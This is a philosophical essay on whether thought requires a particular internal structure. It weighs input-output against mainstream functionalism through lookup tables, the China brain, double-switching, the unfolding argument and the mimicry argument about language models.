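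Work on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes clash with what they have done, illustrates the idea. In a 1950s experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. The students who had received $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who had received $20 did. On the usual explanation, $1 was too little to justify the lie, so these students reduced their discomfort by changing their minds about the tasks.

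A whole-body lookup machine that copied one of these students would give the same rating. But psychologists explain the student's rating by a belief about the tasks, a memory of the payment, and a discomfort that makes the belief change. If they opened the machine, they would find only one sheet leading to another, and would have good reason to withdraw that explanation for the machine's rating. If beliefs are whatever makes such explanations true, the machine has none. This argument is better than the one from natural kinds because it specifies what beliefs do and explains why nothing in the machine does it.

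One weakness of arguing from a machine's internal workings is that an input-output functionalist can say psychologists explain behaviour at two levels. They attribute beliefs to a person, and they describe the mechanism that sustains those beliefs. Opening the machine would then refute a theory about its mechanism without showing that it lacks beliefs.

The other weakness is chauvinism. Beings who never felt dissonance, and so never adjusted their opinions to excuse their conduct, would break one of the laws of human belief. Yet they would still seem to have beliefs, and to be more reasonable than we are. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* raises this problem for the most popular version of *empirical functionalism*, which lets science determine the roles that define mental states. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson object that, on this theory, beings might lack minds because their internal processors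 were better than ours. Requiring only the more important laws could avoid the problem, but someone would have to decide which laws those are.

### The evidence from other animals

Another scientific approach is to compare species. Suppose neuroscientists found some pattern of wiring in people, apes and crows, but not in clams. It would be natural to conclude that this pattern makes an animal intelligent.

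Pelczar replies that intelligent animals also have similar input-output properties, so we can't tell from their likeness which kind of property matters. Pelczar also doubts that their wiring is always similar, and mentions cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses.

The reply is correct but limited. Biologists decide which animals to call intelligent largely by watching what they do, so every animal they call intelligent will have impressive input-output properties. To separate the two explanations, we would need an animal that shares either our wiring or our responses, but not both. It is hardly possible for an animal to share our wiring and respond quite differently, because the wiring produces the responses. An animal with our responses and quite different wiring is possible in principle, but each side would classify it according to its own theory.

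Octopuses make it doubtful that intelligence requires a brain built on the same plan as a mammal's. They don't settle how much internal likeness is required, because both their wiring and their responses differ from ours. An octopus's brain also resembles a human one in some respects, since it consists of neurons whose connections change with experience. Whether the wiring counts as similar depends on how much detail one includes.

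### From neurons to common sense

Whether two systems that respond alike are also alike inside depends on how much detail we use to describe them. Philosophers call this the problem of *grain*. A functionalist needs a requirement general enough to include the Martians but detailed enough to exclude the lookup table.

A famous example, invented by Block and updated by Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, illustrates the fine end of the scale. The people of China use telephones to run a program that copies a human brain neuron by neuron, with each citizen playing the part of one neuron. When calls come in from certain numbers, the citizen calls certain other numbers. The system is connected by radio to a robot, which then behaves as a normal person would. There aren't enough people in China to do this, and they couldn't do it fast enough, but the example seems intelligible.

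Many people feel sure that the China brain has no mental states like ours. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think functionalists can reasonably reject this intuition, because it seems to come from the system's size. An intelligent being as small as a microbe, moving through your brain, would see only widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals, and might insist that there could be no intelligence there. Block agrees that this comparison changes our intuitions, but he replies with a version in which one tiny person controls a robot by consulting a table of its states, so there is no crowd to distract us.

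The China brain copies a person's organisation down to the level of neurons. Pelczar counts David Chalmers among the mainstream functionalists who care about organisation at this level. Chalmers argues that two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same conscious experience. If he is right, the China brain has the same experience as the person it copies.

Chalmers's principle, however, gives only a sufficient condition for having a mind like yours, and leaves open whether a system with a different organisation has a mind. To exclude the lookup table, a functionalist needs a necessary condition, and organisation at the level of neurons is a poor candidate. It would exclude the Martians and, strictly applied, almost everyone else, since no two human brains have exactly the same connections. The requirement must therefore be that a system's organisation is similar enough to a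 human brain's, and the principle doesn't specify how similar is enough.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson prefer *common-sense functionalism*, which uses a much coarser description and defines mental states by the roles that everybody implicitly knows they play. For example, perception gives rise to beliefs, beliefs and desires together lead to action, and current beliefs depend on earlier ones. These roles don't specify whether a brain draws inferences from English sentences or first translates them into something else, so the Martians can have beliefs.

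According to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, common sense rules out thoughts in the lookup table because it holds that beliefs must develop out of earlier ones in the right way. The table therefore refutes input-output functionalism but not common-sense functionalism. They add that we could have seen this at once, since the table intuitively has no thoughts and common-sense functionalism is the version most concerned to respect clear intuitions.

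That makes common-sense functionalism safe from the example, but it also weakens the argument against anyone who doubts the intuition, because the requirement and the verdict both come from what people ordinarily think. It also isn't clear that ordinary opinion is detailed enough. People know that beliefs depend on earlier beliefs, but few have a view about whether the dependence may run through a stored list, because nobody has ever had to deal with someone who worked that way.

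Block's own condition, psychologism, excludes only processing like the lookup table's. Block developed it partly in response to the philosopher Michael Dummett, who wrote in 1976 that a Martian or a robot could understand a language as well as we do, however different its internal mechanisms. Block thinks Dummett's claim contains an important truth, that internal differences alone don't disqualify anyone.

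The table below shows how each requirement applies to the three examples, if one treats it as a necessary condition for thought.

| Requirement | China brain | Martians | Lookup-table machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human brain's organisation, neuron by neuron | Meets it | Fail | Fails |
| The roles that common sense gives to beliefs and desires | Meets it | Meet it | Fails, if common sense is as detailed as Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think |
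| No processing of the lookup table's kind | Meets it | Meet it | Fails |
| The right inputs and outputs | Meets it | Meet it | Meets it |

Block's condition gives the results most people want, but it does so by explicitly ruling out lookup tables, the very machines it is meant to exclude. It also gives mainstream functionalists no reason to doubt that a robot controlled by an artificial neural network has a mind, because such a network isn't a lookup table, even though it isn't much like a brain.

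### The coarsest description

*Canonical Functionalism* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) shows exactly what remains when a description of a system's states omits as much as possible. The paper is about theories of consciousness, but its mathematics applies to any deterministic system with inputs, outputs and internal states.

Kanai and Ma count two states of a system as equivalent if, for every possible series of future inputs, the system would give the same output starting from either one. They merge all equivalent states and leave out any that the system could never reach. They call the result the system's *canonical functional structure*. For example, the four-state machine that tracks odd and even numbers reduces to the two-state one.

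They then prove that any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same canonical structure. Write *B*(*w*) for the output that a system gives after a series of inputs *w*. Once it has received some series *u*, its remaining behaviour is

*B*ᵤ(*v*) = *B*(*uv*),

where *uv* is the series *u* followed by *v*. Two series of inputs lead to the same merged state exactly when they leave the system with the same remaining behaviour. But *B*ᵤ depends only on *B*. So if two systems share *B*, they have the same merged states, and the same inputs take them from one merged state to the next.

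Kanai and Ma apply the theorem to lookup tables. A table that only matches present inputs to present outputs lacks a person's structure, because its outputs don't depend on the past. A table with an entry for every possible history, however, has the whole structure. They don't conclude that such a table is conscious. They say that someone who thinks only the structure matters can't deny that it is conscious just because it is a table, and that anyone who does deny it has to name a further property the table lacks.

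The canonical structure is presented as richer than input-output behaviour because it covers what a system would do as well as what it does. But Pelczar's input-output properties also include dispositions, so a functionalist who cared only about canonical structure would in effect be an input-output functionalist.

The theorem also helps to show what an internal requirement has to be about. It could concern differences between states that no future input would reveal, or how a state is made up of parts, which the canonical structure ignores. Evans's speaker, for example, had a separate state for each word. Merging states according to future behaviour removes any trace of whether the speaker's understanding was divided in that way.

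### Roles that almost anything can fill

A functionalist might also require a system to have internal states that fill the roles of particular beliefs and desires. But almost any system may have such states if we can group its physical conditions however we like. Putnam made an extreme version of this argument in 1988, claiming that every ordinary open physical system implements every machine with a finite number of states, as Ma and Kanai report in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026).

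Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical conditions, *p*1, *p*2, *p*3 and *p*4. The machine that tracks odd and even numbers passes through S1, S2, S1 and S2 as it receives a series of 1s. If "S1" means "*p*1 or *p*3" and "S2" means "*p*2 or *p*4", the rock has gone through the right states in the right order.

The usual reply is that the machine would have done something else if the inputs had been different, and the rock would not, which is also the reason the bucket of water was ruled out at the start. But some very simple systems also respond differently to different inputs. Suppose someone drops pebbles into a tray of wet sand, a large one for each "1" and a small one for each "0", always in a fresh place. If S1 is the group of all patterns with an even number of large dents, and S2 is the group with an odd number, the tray changes state just as the machine would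 for every possible series of inputs, until it runs out of room.

The tray doesn't output "Odd" or "Even". If outputs don't matter, anything that keeps a record of its inputs fills the role, and the requirement is trivial. If outputs do matter, someone has to attach a device that reads the dents and gives the right answer. The tray and device together then have the right input-output behaviour, and describing them in terms of S1 and S2 adds nothing further. In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith says the arguments he examined in 2009 have this form. Their conclusion is that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour.

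The same trick works for the lookup-table machine. Let *R* be the set of sheets that would be open when the person the machine copies believed that the rooster was crowing. Let *C* be the set for the belief that if the rooster is crowing, the Sun is about to rise, and let *S* be the set for the belief that the Sun is about to rise. If the person would always draw the conclusion during a short silence, then a short silence will take the machine from any sheet in both *R* and *C* to a sheet in *S*. The machine therefore has states related as a simple functional definition requires.

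Functionalists who want to exclude the machine have to reject such groups as gerrymandered. They could require that a genuine state correspond to a natural physical property, or that different beliefs involve different parts of the system. But the point of functionalism was that a state's physical make-up doesn't matter as long as the state plays its role, and these restrictions make it matter to some extent. They are also risky, because countless arrangements of neurons could amount to your belief about the rooster, and nobody knows whether those arrangements form a natural group. A Martian's beliefs might look gerrymandered to us even if ours didn't.

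Still, scientists regularly distinguish real properties from arbitrary groupings. Countless arrangements of molecules have a temperature of 20 degrees, but temperature is a real property because people can change it by heating or cooling and predict what will follow. This suggests that functionalists should identify a system's states by what happens when someone changes them.

### Intervening on the inside

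Ma and Kanai make a proposal of this kind. Their paper is about consciousness, as is *Canonical Functionalism*, which they also worked on together. Their main opponents say that computation exists only in an observer's interpretation, since the same series of voltages can be read as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock-market prices. Ma and Kanai agree that such labels are arbitrary, but point out that they don't affect what a circuit does when someone changes one of its voltages.

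They set two conditions for a computational property to be a candidate for explaining consciousness. Renaming the system's variables must not change the property. The property must also depend on an organisation in which the variables constrain one another, so that changing one alters how the others develop, and this organisation must be evident in how the system responds to such changes.

The theorist still has to choose which parts to treat as variables and which changes to consider. Ma and Kanai reply that such a choice can be wrong, because the theorist uses it to predict effects that may not occur, whereas a label can't be wrong in this way. This is a good answer to the rock example, because someone who warmed the rock to move it from "S1" to "S2" would soon find that they couldn't use the groups to predict how it would respond to a "1".

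Ma and Kanai use the test to distinguish a lookup table from a type of network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. A small example has four nodes, each either + or −, and stores the pattern + + − −. Nodes that match in the stored pattern push each other to match, and nodes that differ push each other to differ. Each node in turn takes the value that most of the others push it towards. If someone flips the first node, the other three push it back. If someone flips any three nodes, the network instead settles into − − + +, which the same connections also store.

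A lookup table could list the network's final pattern for each of the 16 possible starting patterns. It would have the same inputs and outputs as the network but no intermediate steps, so nobody could flip a node halfway through and watch the others correct it. Ma and Kanai conclude that a lookup table lacks the required organisation and that its response to such changes is either undefined or degenerate.

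This is true of a table that stores only final answers, but not of every table. Suppose a machine has four memory cells, one for each node, and looks up each cell's next value in a list. If someone flips a cell, the machine looks up the altered pattern and follows the list to flip the cell back, exactly as the network does. Similarly, the demon's notebook described complete states of a brain, so a brain that the demon controlled would respond normally to a surgeon's probe.

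The whole-body machine doesn't record a brain's internal states, but it has an internal state of its own, the number of the open sheet. If someone changed one digit of that number, the machine would open a different sheet, give different responses and go on to other sheets, so the change would affect all the digits of later sheet numbers. In the literal sense, then, the machine's variables do constrain one another.

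Ma and Kanai suggest that *effective information* could help to identify the right level of description. Roughly, it measures how much a system's next state reveals about its current state when someone has set the current state at random. They say that the lookup table lacks the kind of causal organisation this measures, but a tree-shaped table scores higher than the small network. Once every node in the network has updated in turn, the 16 starting patterns have led to just two final patterns, eight to each, so the final pattern gives only log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information about the starting one. In a tree-shaped table, each sheet has only one predecessor. If someone chose at random among 16 sheets that all listed the same input, the next sheet would identify the chosen one, which gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

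One could exclude the machine by requiring it to respond to internal changes as the system it copies would. Ma and Kanai sometimes seem to mean this, since they complain that the table doesn't share the network's organised set of states. But Martians don't share ours either, and a surgeon's probe would affect them differently, so on this reading the test is chauvinistic. If the test requires only that internal variables affect one another in some systematic way, it admits the machine. Researchers can use the test to examine a system's organisation at a chosen grain, but they still need a way to choose the grain.

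Ma and Kanai argue that their second condition is necessary. Without it, they say, a complete lookup table would count as computationally identical to any system with the same responses, and most theorists think the two are computationally distinct. An input-output functionalist can agree that they are distinct, since two calculators can use different methods and both still add. The argument needs a reason to think that this computational difference affects whether a system has a mind, but Ma and Kanai assume that it does.

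Functionalists also don't need to exclude the lookup table to answer opponents who say that computation depends on an observer. The machine's wiring and input determine which sheet it opens next, whatever anyone calls the sheets. Ma and Kanai cite the canonical structure as an example of organisation that doesn't depend on labels, and a complete lookup table has the same canonical structure as the person it copies.

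## Cases that change the inside and leave the outside alone

Ma and Kanai describe a system's organisation by what happens when someone changes one of its parts. Pelczar considers an operation that changes part of the brain but prevents the change from having any effect.

Suppose neuroscientists find a region of your brain, X, that is in its "open" state when and only when you believe the library is open, and in its "closed" state when and only when you believe it is closed. You currently believe it is closed. Surgeons then put X into its "open" state and, at the same time, alter its connections so that the change makes no difference to the rest of your brain. Your input-output properties stay the same. If someone asks, you will still say that the library is closed, and you will still leave your books at home.

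Pelczar calls this *deep brain double-switching*. According to perimetric functionalism, you still believe that the library is closed. A critic might say that you now obviously believe it is open, because X is in the state that has always gone with that belief.

Pelczar answers with the analogy of a magnet on the end of a wooden dowel. Twisting the dowel spins the magnet, which produces an electrical field, and the faster the dowel turns, the stronger the field. Someone who had only seen the two turn together might think the dowel produced the field. But if the joint comes loose and the dowel turns by itself, those observations give no reason to expect a field. X is like the dowel, and the brain's surface is like the magnet. Before the operation, X was in its "open" state exactly when your brain had the input-output properties of someone who believed the library was open, so the correlation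 can't show whether it is X's state or those properties that matter.

Pelczar's magnet analogy can't show that the surface matters either. We know the magnet produces the field because people have spun magnets without dowels, but nobody has a comparable test for belief. Pelczar uses the analogy only to show that the answer isn't obvious.

### Would a mainstream functionalist object?

Functionalists identify a belief by its role, and the operation changes X's role. The surgeons could do this by swapping X's connections, as an electrician might rewire a light switch so that "down" turns the light on. X's "open" state would then do everything its "closed" state used to do, so a functionalist should say that the "open" state is now the belief that the library is closed. Alternatively, the surgeons could disconnect X, leaving it with no role, and install a new part to take over its old role.

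In both cases, mainstream and input-output functionalists can agree that your belief hasn't changed. Those more likely to disagree are people who identify each belief with a type of physical state, and perhaps followers of Lewis, who hold that a state can count as a belief because of what it normally does in other people.

A better test would change your other thoughts but not your behaviour. Suppose the surgeons flip X but leave its connections alone, and install a filter just before your motor neurons. X's "open" state now combines with your wish to return a book and leads to a plan to go out. The filter blocks the plan and makes your motor neurons do whatever they would have done without the flip. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) discusses a similar case of Searle's. In that case, surgeons gradually replace a patient's neurons with silicon chips. The patient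 wants to cry out that they are going blind, but hears their own voice calmly report a red object.

Here a mainstream functionalist has good reason to say that you believe the library is open, because X's new state interacts with your other beliefs and desires as that belief would. An input-output functionalist has to say that the person who controls your body still believes the library is closed. But the filter must compute what you would have done in response to every possible future input, so it needs to be about as capable as a second brain. There may then be two thinkers in your head, one of whom has lost control of the body. Pelczar accepts a similar conclusion in the case of Nestor, described below.

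### Evidence that nobody could have

What you say you believe can't settle whether double-switching changes your belief, because you would say the same thing either way. That leaves introspection, which Pelczar thinks is often wrong about beliefs. Some racists sincerely think they believe in racial equality, some people wrongly think they believe their partners are faithful, and some philosophers wrongly think they doubt that there is an external world. Pelczar cites psychological research on such errors, beginning with work by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977. So even if it seemed to you that you now believed the library was open, you might be mistaken.

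Pelczar also suggests how the mistake could arise. When you introspect, your brain may check X, the simplest part that normally varies with the belief, because checking all your dispositions would take more work. A car's temperature gauge is similar. It shows the reading of a thermometer attached to the engine, and it is usually reliable. If the thermometer comes loose and cools, the gauge will show a fall in temperature even though the engine is as hot as before.

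This explanation doesn't fit the operation. The surgeons have stopped X from affecting the rest of your brain, so no mechanism outside X could still read its state. Believing that you believe something is also a cognitive property, so perimetric functionalism identifies it with an input-output property. The operation hasn't changed any of those, so the theory implies that you haven't acquired any new belief, true or false. At most, the gauge can serve as a reply to a critic who insists that you would notice a change. The gauge would fit better if the surgeons cut X off from most of your behaviour but not from what you say about your beliefs. But that would change your input-output properties, since you would report that you believed the library was open and still leave your books at home.

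Pelczar says that nobody else could have evidence of a change in belief either. A surgeon could see that X had changed, but not whether your belief had. There could still be a fact about whether it had. No evidence remains of whether a particular dinosaur sneezed on a particular morning, yet it either did or didn't. Similarly, if belief has an internal requirement, a system could fail to meet it even if no conversation could reveal the failure.

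Belief differs from sneezing in that people posit beliefs to explain things. After double-switching, X explains nothing that happens inside or outside your brain, so there is no reason to call its state a belief. This is a good objection to the critic who thinks X alone determines what you believe.

It is much less effective against a requirement about how beliefs interact. In the case with the filter, X's new state explains why your brain forms a plan to go out, and a neuroscientist could record the activity involved, even though your behaviour gives no evidence of it. A lack of behavioural evidence makes it harder to know when a system meets an internal requirement, but it doesn't show that no such requirement exists.

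### One brain inside another

In the case of Nestor, your brain works exactly as it does now, but two structures connect it to a body just like that of the film star Jackie Chan. One receives the body's sensory signals and sends signals to your brain. The other receives your brain's output and controls the body's muscles. Together, the two structures have the same input-output properties as the surface of Chan's brain.

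This looks like a problem for perimetric functionalism, which may seem to imply that you now know Chinese even though nothing in your brain has changed. Pelczar replies that Nestor is two thinkers. One is you, with all your old beliefs, many of which are now false, such as your belief that you have a body whose eyes are reading this page. The other has a mind just like Chan's, and your brain is part of that thinker's internal wiring.

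Mainstream functionalists can agree that you still think, since your brain has kept its organisation. Whether they accept the second thinker depends on how the added structures work, which Pelczar doesn't specify. If those structures contain a copy of Chan's organisation and use your brain only to relay signals, the mainstream view also implies a second thinker. If your brain does most of the processing through some elaborate code, the whole may not be organised like Chan's mind.

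Nestor is based on Searle's Chinese room. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines being locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can identify the characters only by their shapes. Some of the sheets contain a story and others questions about it, but he doesn't know this. He uses the rules to work out which characters to hand out in response, and to people outside, the results are as good as a native speaker's answers.

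Searle's example was a response to programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger arrived burnt, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it. Some researchers said the program understood the story. Searle objects that a person could follow the same program without understanding a word, so following it can't be enough for understanding.

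One reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He argues that the whole system would then be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so nothing in the system would.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson agree with part of this in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*. They think that a room that only exchanges text doesn't understand Chinese, because it can respond to the word for "book" but not to a book. In their example of Tex, this limitation is removed because his calculations control a robot in Kowloon. They conclude that the robot's mind, Lin, does understand Chinese.

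If Tex memorised his book of instructions, they say, he and Lin would be two individuals sharing a brain. They compare this to an Apple Macintosh that runs Microsoft Windows by imitating the chip in another kind of computer. The Macintosh's own operating system directs all the calculations, but it can't report which menus appear in Windows.

This comparison shows that Searle's answer is flawed, because Tex's not understanding Chinese doesn't imply that no system inside Tex understands it. But the comparison doesn't prove that Lin understands Chinese. Searle complains that the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the system has the right inputs, outputs and program, and whether those are enough is what is in dispute.

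Mainstream functionalists can't easily use the Chinese room against Pelczar, because Searle means it to apply to any program, including one with the same organisation as a human mind. They can, however, ask what kind of instructions Tex follows. Chalmers describes turning a brain into something like a Chinese room. Tiny people replace the neurons one at a time, then gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. The records would preserve the brain's organisation, and Chalmers argues that the system would have the brain's experiences, although the person doing the work would not. If Tex's book were a lookup table, it wouldn't preserve that organisation.

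The three views therefore disagree about which of these systems think:

| | Input-output functionalism | Mainstream functionalism | Searle |
|---|---|---|---|
| You, inside Nestor | Thinks | Thinks | Thinks |
| The second thinker in Nestor | Thinks | Thinks only if the whole has a suitable organisation | Thinks only if the whole has causal powers equal to a brain's |
| Lin, with a book organised like a speaker's mind | Thinks | Thinks | Doesn't think |
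| Lin, with a lookup table | Thinks | Doesn't think | Doesn't think |

The table assumes that Tex works fast enough for Lin to match a person's response times.

Nestor also makes it hard for input-output functionalists to limit the number of thinkers. Your brain has its own surface inside Nestor because the added structures aren't part of it. But one could equally treat your sensory neurons as structures that surround the rest of your brain. The rest would then have its own surface and input-output properties, and might count as another thinker. Searle similarly warns that all sorts of subsystems with no mental life would turn out to have minds. Mainstream functionalists have a related problem, since your brain without one neuron has almost the same organisation as your whole brain. But they can at least reject a subsystem that has the right responses but the wrong organisation.

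### Dancing qualia

Chalmers uses a similar operation to defend the principle that the same detailed organisation always brings the same conscious experiences. Suppose the principle is false and a silicon copy of your brain sees blue where you see red. Surgeons could turn your brain into the copy by replacing a tenth of it at a time. Ten unnoticeable changes couldn't add up to the difference between red and blue, so the colours before and after at least one step must differ enough that you would notice if you experienced both.

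The surgeons install the chips for that step in your head as a spare circuit, with a switch that puts either the chips or your own neurons in control. Each time they flip the switch, your experience of the apple's colour changes. But the organisation of your brain stays the same, so you behave as before and don't notice the change. Chalmers calls these changing experiences *dancing qualia*. It seems very implausible that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change, so Chalmers concludes that the copy sees red too.

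To notice the change, you would have to form a new belief. Chalmers says a belief must show up in how a system functions, "perhaps not in behavior, but at least in some process". Since the chips have the same organisation as the neurons they replace, no process changes in a way that could correspond to a new belief. Chalmers claims only that dancing qualia are naturally impossible. He accepts that the argument doesn't rule out tiny differences in shade or changes at the edge of your attention.

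Pelczar's version is about Blocky, whose brain is just like yours except that a workbook of spreadsheets replaces the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. The workbook exchanges exactly the same signals with the rest of the brain as your visual cortex does. A switch connects your cortex to Blocky's brain and the workbook to yours. Pelczar argues as follows:

- Flipping the switch doesn't change Blocky's input-output properties, so it doesn't change Blocky's beliefs.
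- Blocky therefore continues to believe that nothing has happened to his visual experience.
- A sane and sober person couldn't be wrong about such a sudden and dramatic change, so Blocky's experience stays the same.
- After the switch, Blocky's brain is physically just like yours was before, so Blocky then has the experience you had.
- Blocky must therefore have had the same experience as you all along.

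Pelczar extends this reasoning to the other senses and concludes that a complete Blockhead would have a normal person's conscious experience.

The premise that Blocky's beliefs stay the same needs more support here than in Chalmers's version, because the workbook doesn't have the organisation of a visual cortex and flipping the switch therefore changes Blocky's internal processes. Pelczar relies on perimetric functionalism to support the premise. If belief has an internal requirement and flipping the switch affects whether Blocky meets it, the premise is false.

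If the workbook replaces only the visual cortex, however, a mainstream functionalist may have to accept the premise. The workbook sends the same signals as the cortex, so the rest of the brain works exactly as before. Blocky's beliefs about his experience don't change if they depend only on how those other regions are organised.

The premise becomes much more doubtful as spreadsheets replace more of the brain. On the mainstream view, a complete Blockhead has no beliefs about its experience, so it can't have mistaken ones. Chalmers makes a similar point about a system with no experience, in which there is "nobody in there to be wrong". If belief requires the right internal processes, Pelczar's conclusion about Blockhead would not follow, even if the argument about Blocky's eyesight were sound.

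The workbook's size is another difficulty. If the laws of nature rule out a big enough workbook, it is naturally impossible for Blocky to have different experiences from yours, but only because it is naturally impossible for Blocky to exist. An artificial network with the same inputs and outputs as the visual cortex would be a better replacement.

### Unfolding a network

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use such networks to argue against what they call *causal structure theories*, which explain consciousness by how a system's parts affect one another. According to one of these, recurrent processing theory, consciousness arises when signals loop back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Another, integrated information theory, uses a quantity called φ to measure how far a system forms an integrated whole. Both theories imply that a *feedforward*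 network isn't conscious, because its signals travel in only one direction.

But one can "unfold" a looping network into a feedforward one. The method is to make a separate copy of its units for each moment and connect each copy to the next. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) includes a proof that a network of *n* units (of the type it covers) that runs for *T* steps unfolds into

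*n*(*T* + 1) units,

with no integrated information. The paper also compares two small networks whose output matches their input with exactly the same probability, about 58%. One has a φ of 0.28 bits and the other has a φ of zero.

An unfolded network grows linearly with running time, far more slowly than a lookup table. Unfolding a 1,000-unit network that runs at 100 steps a second would take about 360 million units for an hour of operation. This slower growth makes it a more realistic example than Blockhead of a system with the same responses and a different interior, though it would need a connection to the outside at each step to keep receiving input.

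The unfolded network is a less persuasive example of a system that can't think. Each copy of the units depends on the one before, and together the copies go through the same steps as the original network. If the original has separate beliefs that combine in inferences, the unfolded version has counterparts of them. A functionalist who requires such structure for thought has little reason to deny that the unfolded network thinks.

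Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment could show that only the looping network was conscious. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, such as people's reports, and both networks would give the same reports. Looking inside the networks wouldn't help, because scientists can't assume in advance which kind of brain activity indicates consciousness. They conclude that causal structure theories are either false or impossible to test. In one example, a feedforward implant replaces the parts of a person's brain that process sound. Like Blocky, the person describes their experience exactly as before.

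Supporters of integrated information theory hold that systems with the same responses can differ in consciousness. *Consciousness* (2014) defends this view against functionalists. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) illustrates it with three simple systems that could each open a tollbooth gate after eight coins but differ in their internal causal structure.

Critics can also reject the restriction on looking inside. Researchers could find out which brain processes accompany experience in people, whose reports they have good reason to trust, and then give less weight to reports from a system without those processes. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, call for a science of causal structure theories that goes beyond functionalism and behaviourism. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure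 theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that if reports don't depend on what integrated information theory calls consciousness, we can't trust reports of experience, on which the theory's own axioms rest.

Researchers also disagree about how many theories the argument affects. Doerig and colleagues think it does not affect functionalist theories. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain, and a feedforward network can make information available in this way by copying it from each layer to the next. But some theories have more than one interpretation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that recurrent processing theory can be interpreted as requiring either a looping algorithm or physical loops, and unfolding is a problem only for the second interpretation.

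*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) argues that the substitution argument also applies to functionalist theories, because a program can be replaced just as a network can. For any function a computer can calculate, there is a shortest program that calculates it. If a theory of consciousness gives different results for that program and a longer one with the same outputs, Hoel counts the theory as false, because the behavioural evidence is the same for both. If the theory always gives the same result for both, the longer program's workings are irrelevant to it.

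Hoel calls a theory trivial if it says that anything with the right inputs and outputs is conscious. Scientists also judge consciousness by inputs and outputs, so no experiment could show that such a theory was wrong. Hoel argues that no testable, non-trivial theory could count today's large language models as conscious, and concludes that they aren't. But that conclusion also assumes that the truth about consciousness must be testable.

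Someone who makes the same assumption about belief could reject internal requirements that never affect behaviour. But the assumption would also create a problem for input-output functionalism about belief, because no behavioural test could detect a system that had a thinker's inputs and outputs but no beliefs.

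## Internal structure as evidence of thought

In practice, nobody observes all of a system's dispositions. A judge can ask a machine a few thousand questions and then has to guess how it would answer the rest. Looking inside the machine can help with that guess, just as an engineer can inspect a bridge's girders to find out whether it would carry a forty-tonne lorry. The girders are good evidence that the bridge is strong, but being strong doesn't consist in having girders, since a stone arch can be just as strong.

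The claim that internal structure matters to thought can be constitutive or evidential. The constitutive claim is that a system without a certain structure wouldn't think, however it responded. The evidential claim is that internal structure helps us find out whether a system thinks when its behaviour might mislead us. Mainstream functionalists need the constitutive claim. The evidential claim is much easier to defend, and arguments for it are easy to mistake for arguments that thought requires a certain internal structure.

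Eric Schwitzgebel has written about internal structure both as part of what having a mind consists in and as evidence of one. *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* considers how closely a robot's internal mechanisms would have to resemble ours for a functionalist to credit it with a mind like ours. A single giant lookup table is "probably too different", but a robot would probably be close enough if its subsystems divided the visual world into objects, stored long-term memories, combined words by grammatical rules and monitored its goals. These are constitutive claims, and Schwitzgebel states them without arguing for them. Schwitzgebel's argument about mimicry is purely evidential.

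### How mimicry weakens the evidence

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) compare an alien that steps out of a spaceship and greets you with a robot that rolls off a factory floor and does the same. They think you should assume by default that the alien is conscious. They suppose that creatures capable of complex communication, cooperation and pursuit of goals evolve at least a thousand times in the observable universe, and argue that we would be strangely lucky to be among the few conscious ones. They don't think a robot designed to imitate people deserves the same assumption, even if it behaves just as impressively.

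The difference lies in what explains the behaviour. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs, which are toxic, so predators that avoid monarchs avoid viceroys too. The viceroy has its wing pattern because of how predators react to the resemblance, and not because the viceroy is toxic. Schwitzgebel and Pober find the same structure in a talking toy and in a language model:

| | Butterflies | Toy | Language model |
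|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Monarch | English speaker | Human writer |
| Observable sign | Wing pattern | "Hello" | "The capital of California is Sacramento" |
| What the sign indicates in the original | Toxicity | Intention to greet | Knowledge of the capital |
| Mimic | Viceroy | Toy | ChatGPT |
| Receiver | Predator | Child | User |

Their argument has two premises. The first is that when a mimic shows a sign that indicates some feature in the original, the sign isn't normally enough to infer that the mimic has the feature too. The second is that an important range of AI systems mimic signs that indicate consciousness in people. So we can't infer from those signs that these systems are conscious. The argument is about consciousness, but the California example shows that the feature can also be knowledge or belief.

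Probabilities make the reasoning clearer. How strongly a sign supports the presence of a feature depends on the ratio

Pr(sign | feature present) / Pr(sign | feature absent).

Suppose you start out 50% sure that a creature would mean it if it greeted you. An alien might greet you with probability 0.9 if it would mean it and 0.01 if it wouldn't. A greeting is then 90 times as likely from a sincere alien, so after receiving one you should be about 99% sure. A machine built to sound friendly might greet you with probability 0.9 if it would mean it and 0.8 if it wouldn't. Its greeting is only about 1.1 times as likely if it is sincere, so you should be about 53% sure. These numbers are invented, but they show that mimicry makes a greeting weaker evidence of sincerity without making it evidence against sincerity.

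Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models are mimics because pretraining rewards a model only for matching human text. The model's responses would have been different if the texts had been different, even in the same world, but not if only the world had been different. Later training can also reward correct answers or reaching a goal, which makes a model less of a pure mimic, but they think the patterns from pretraining still mainly explain why its output resembles ours.

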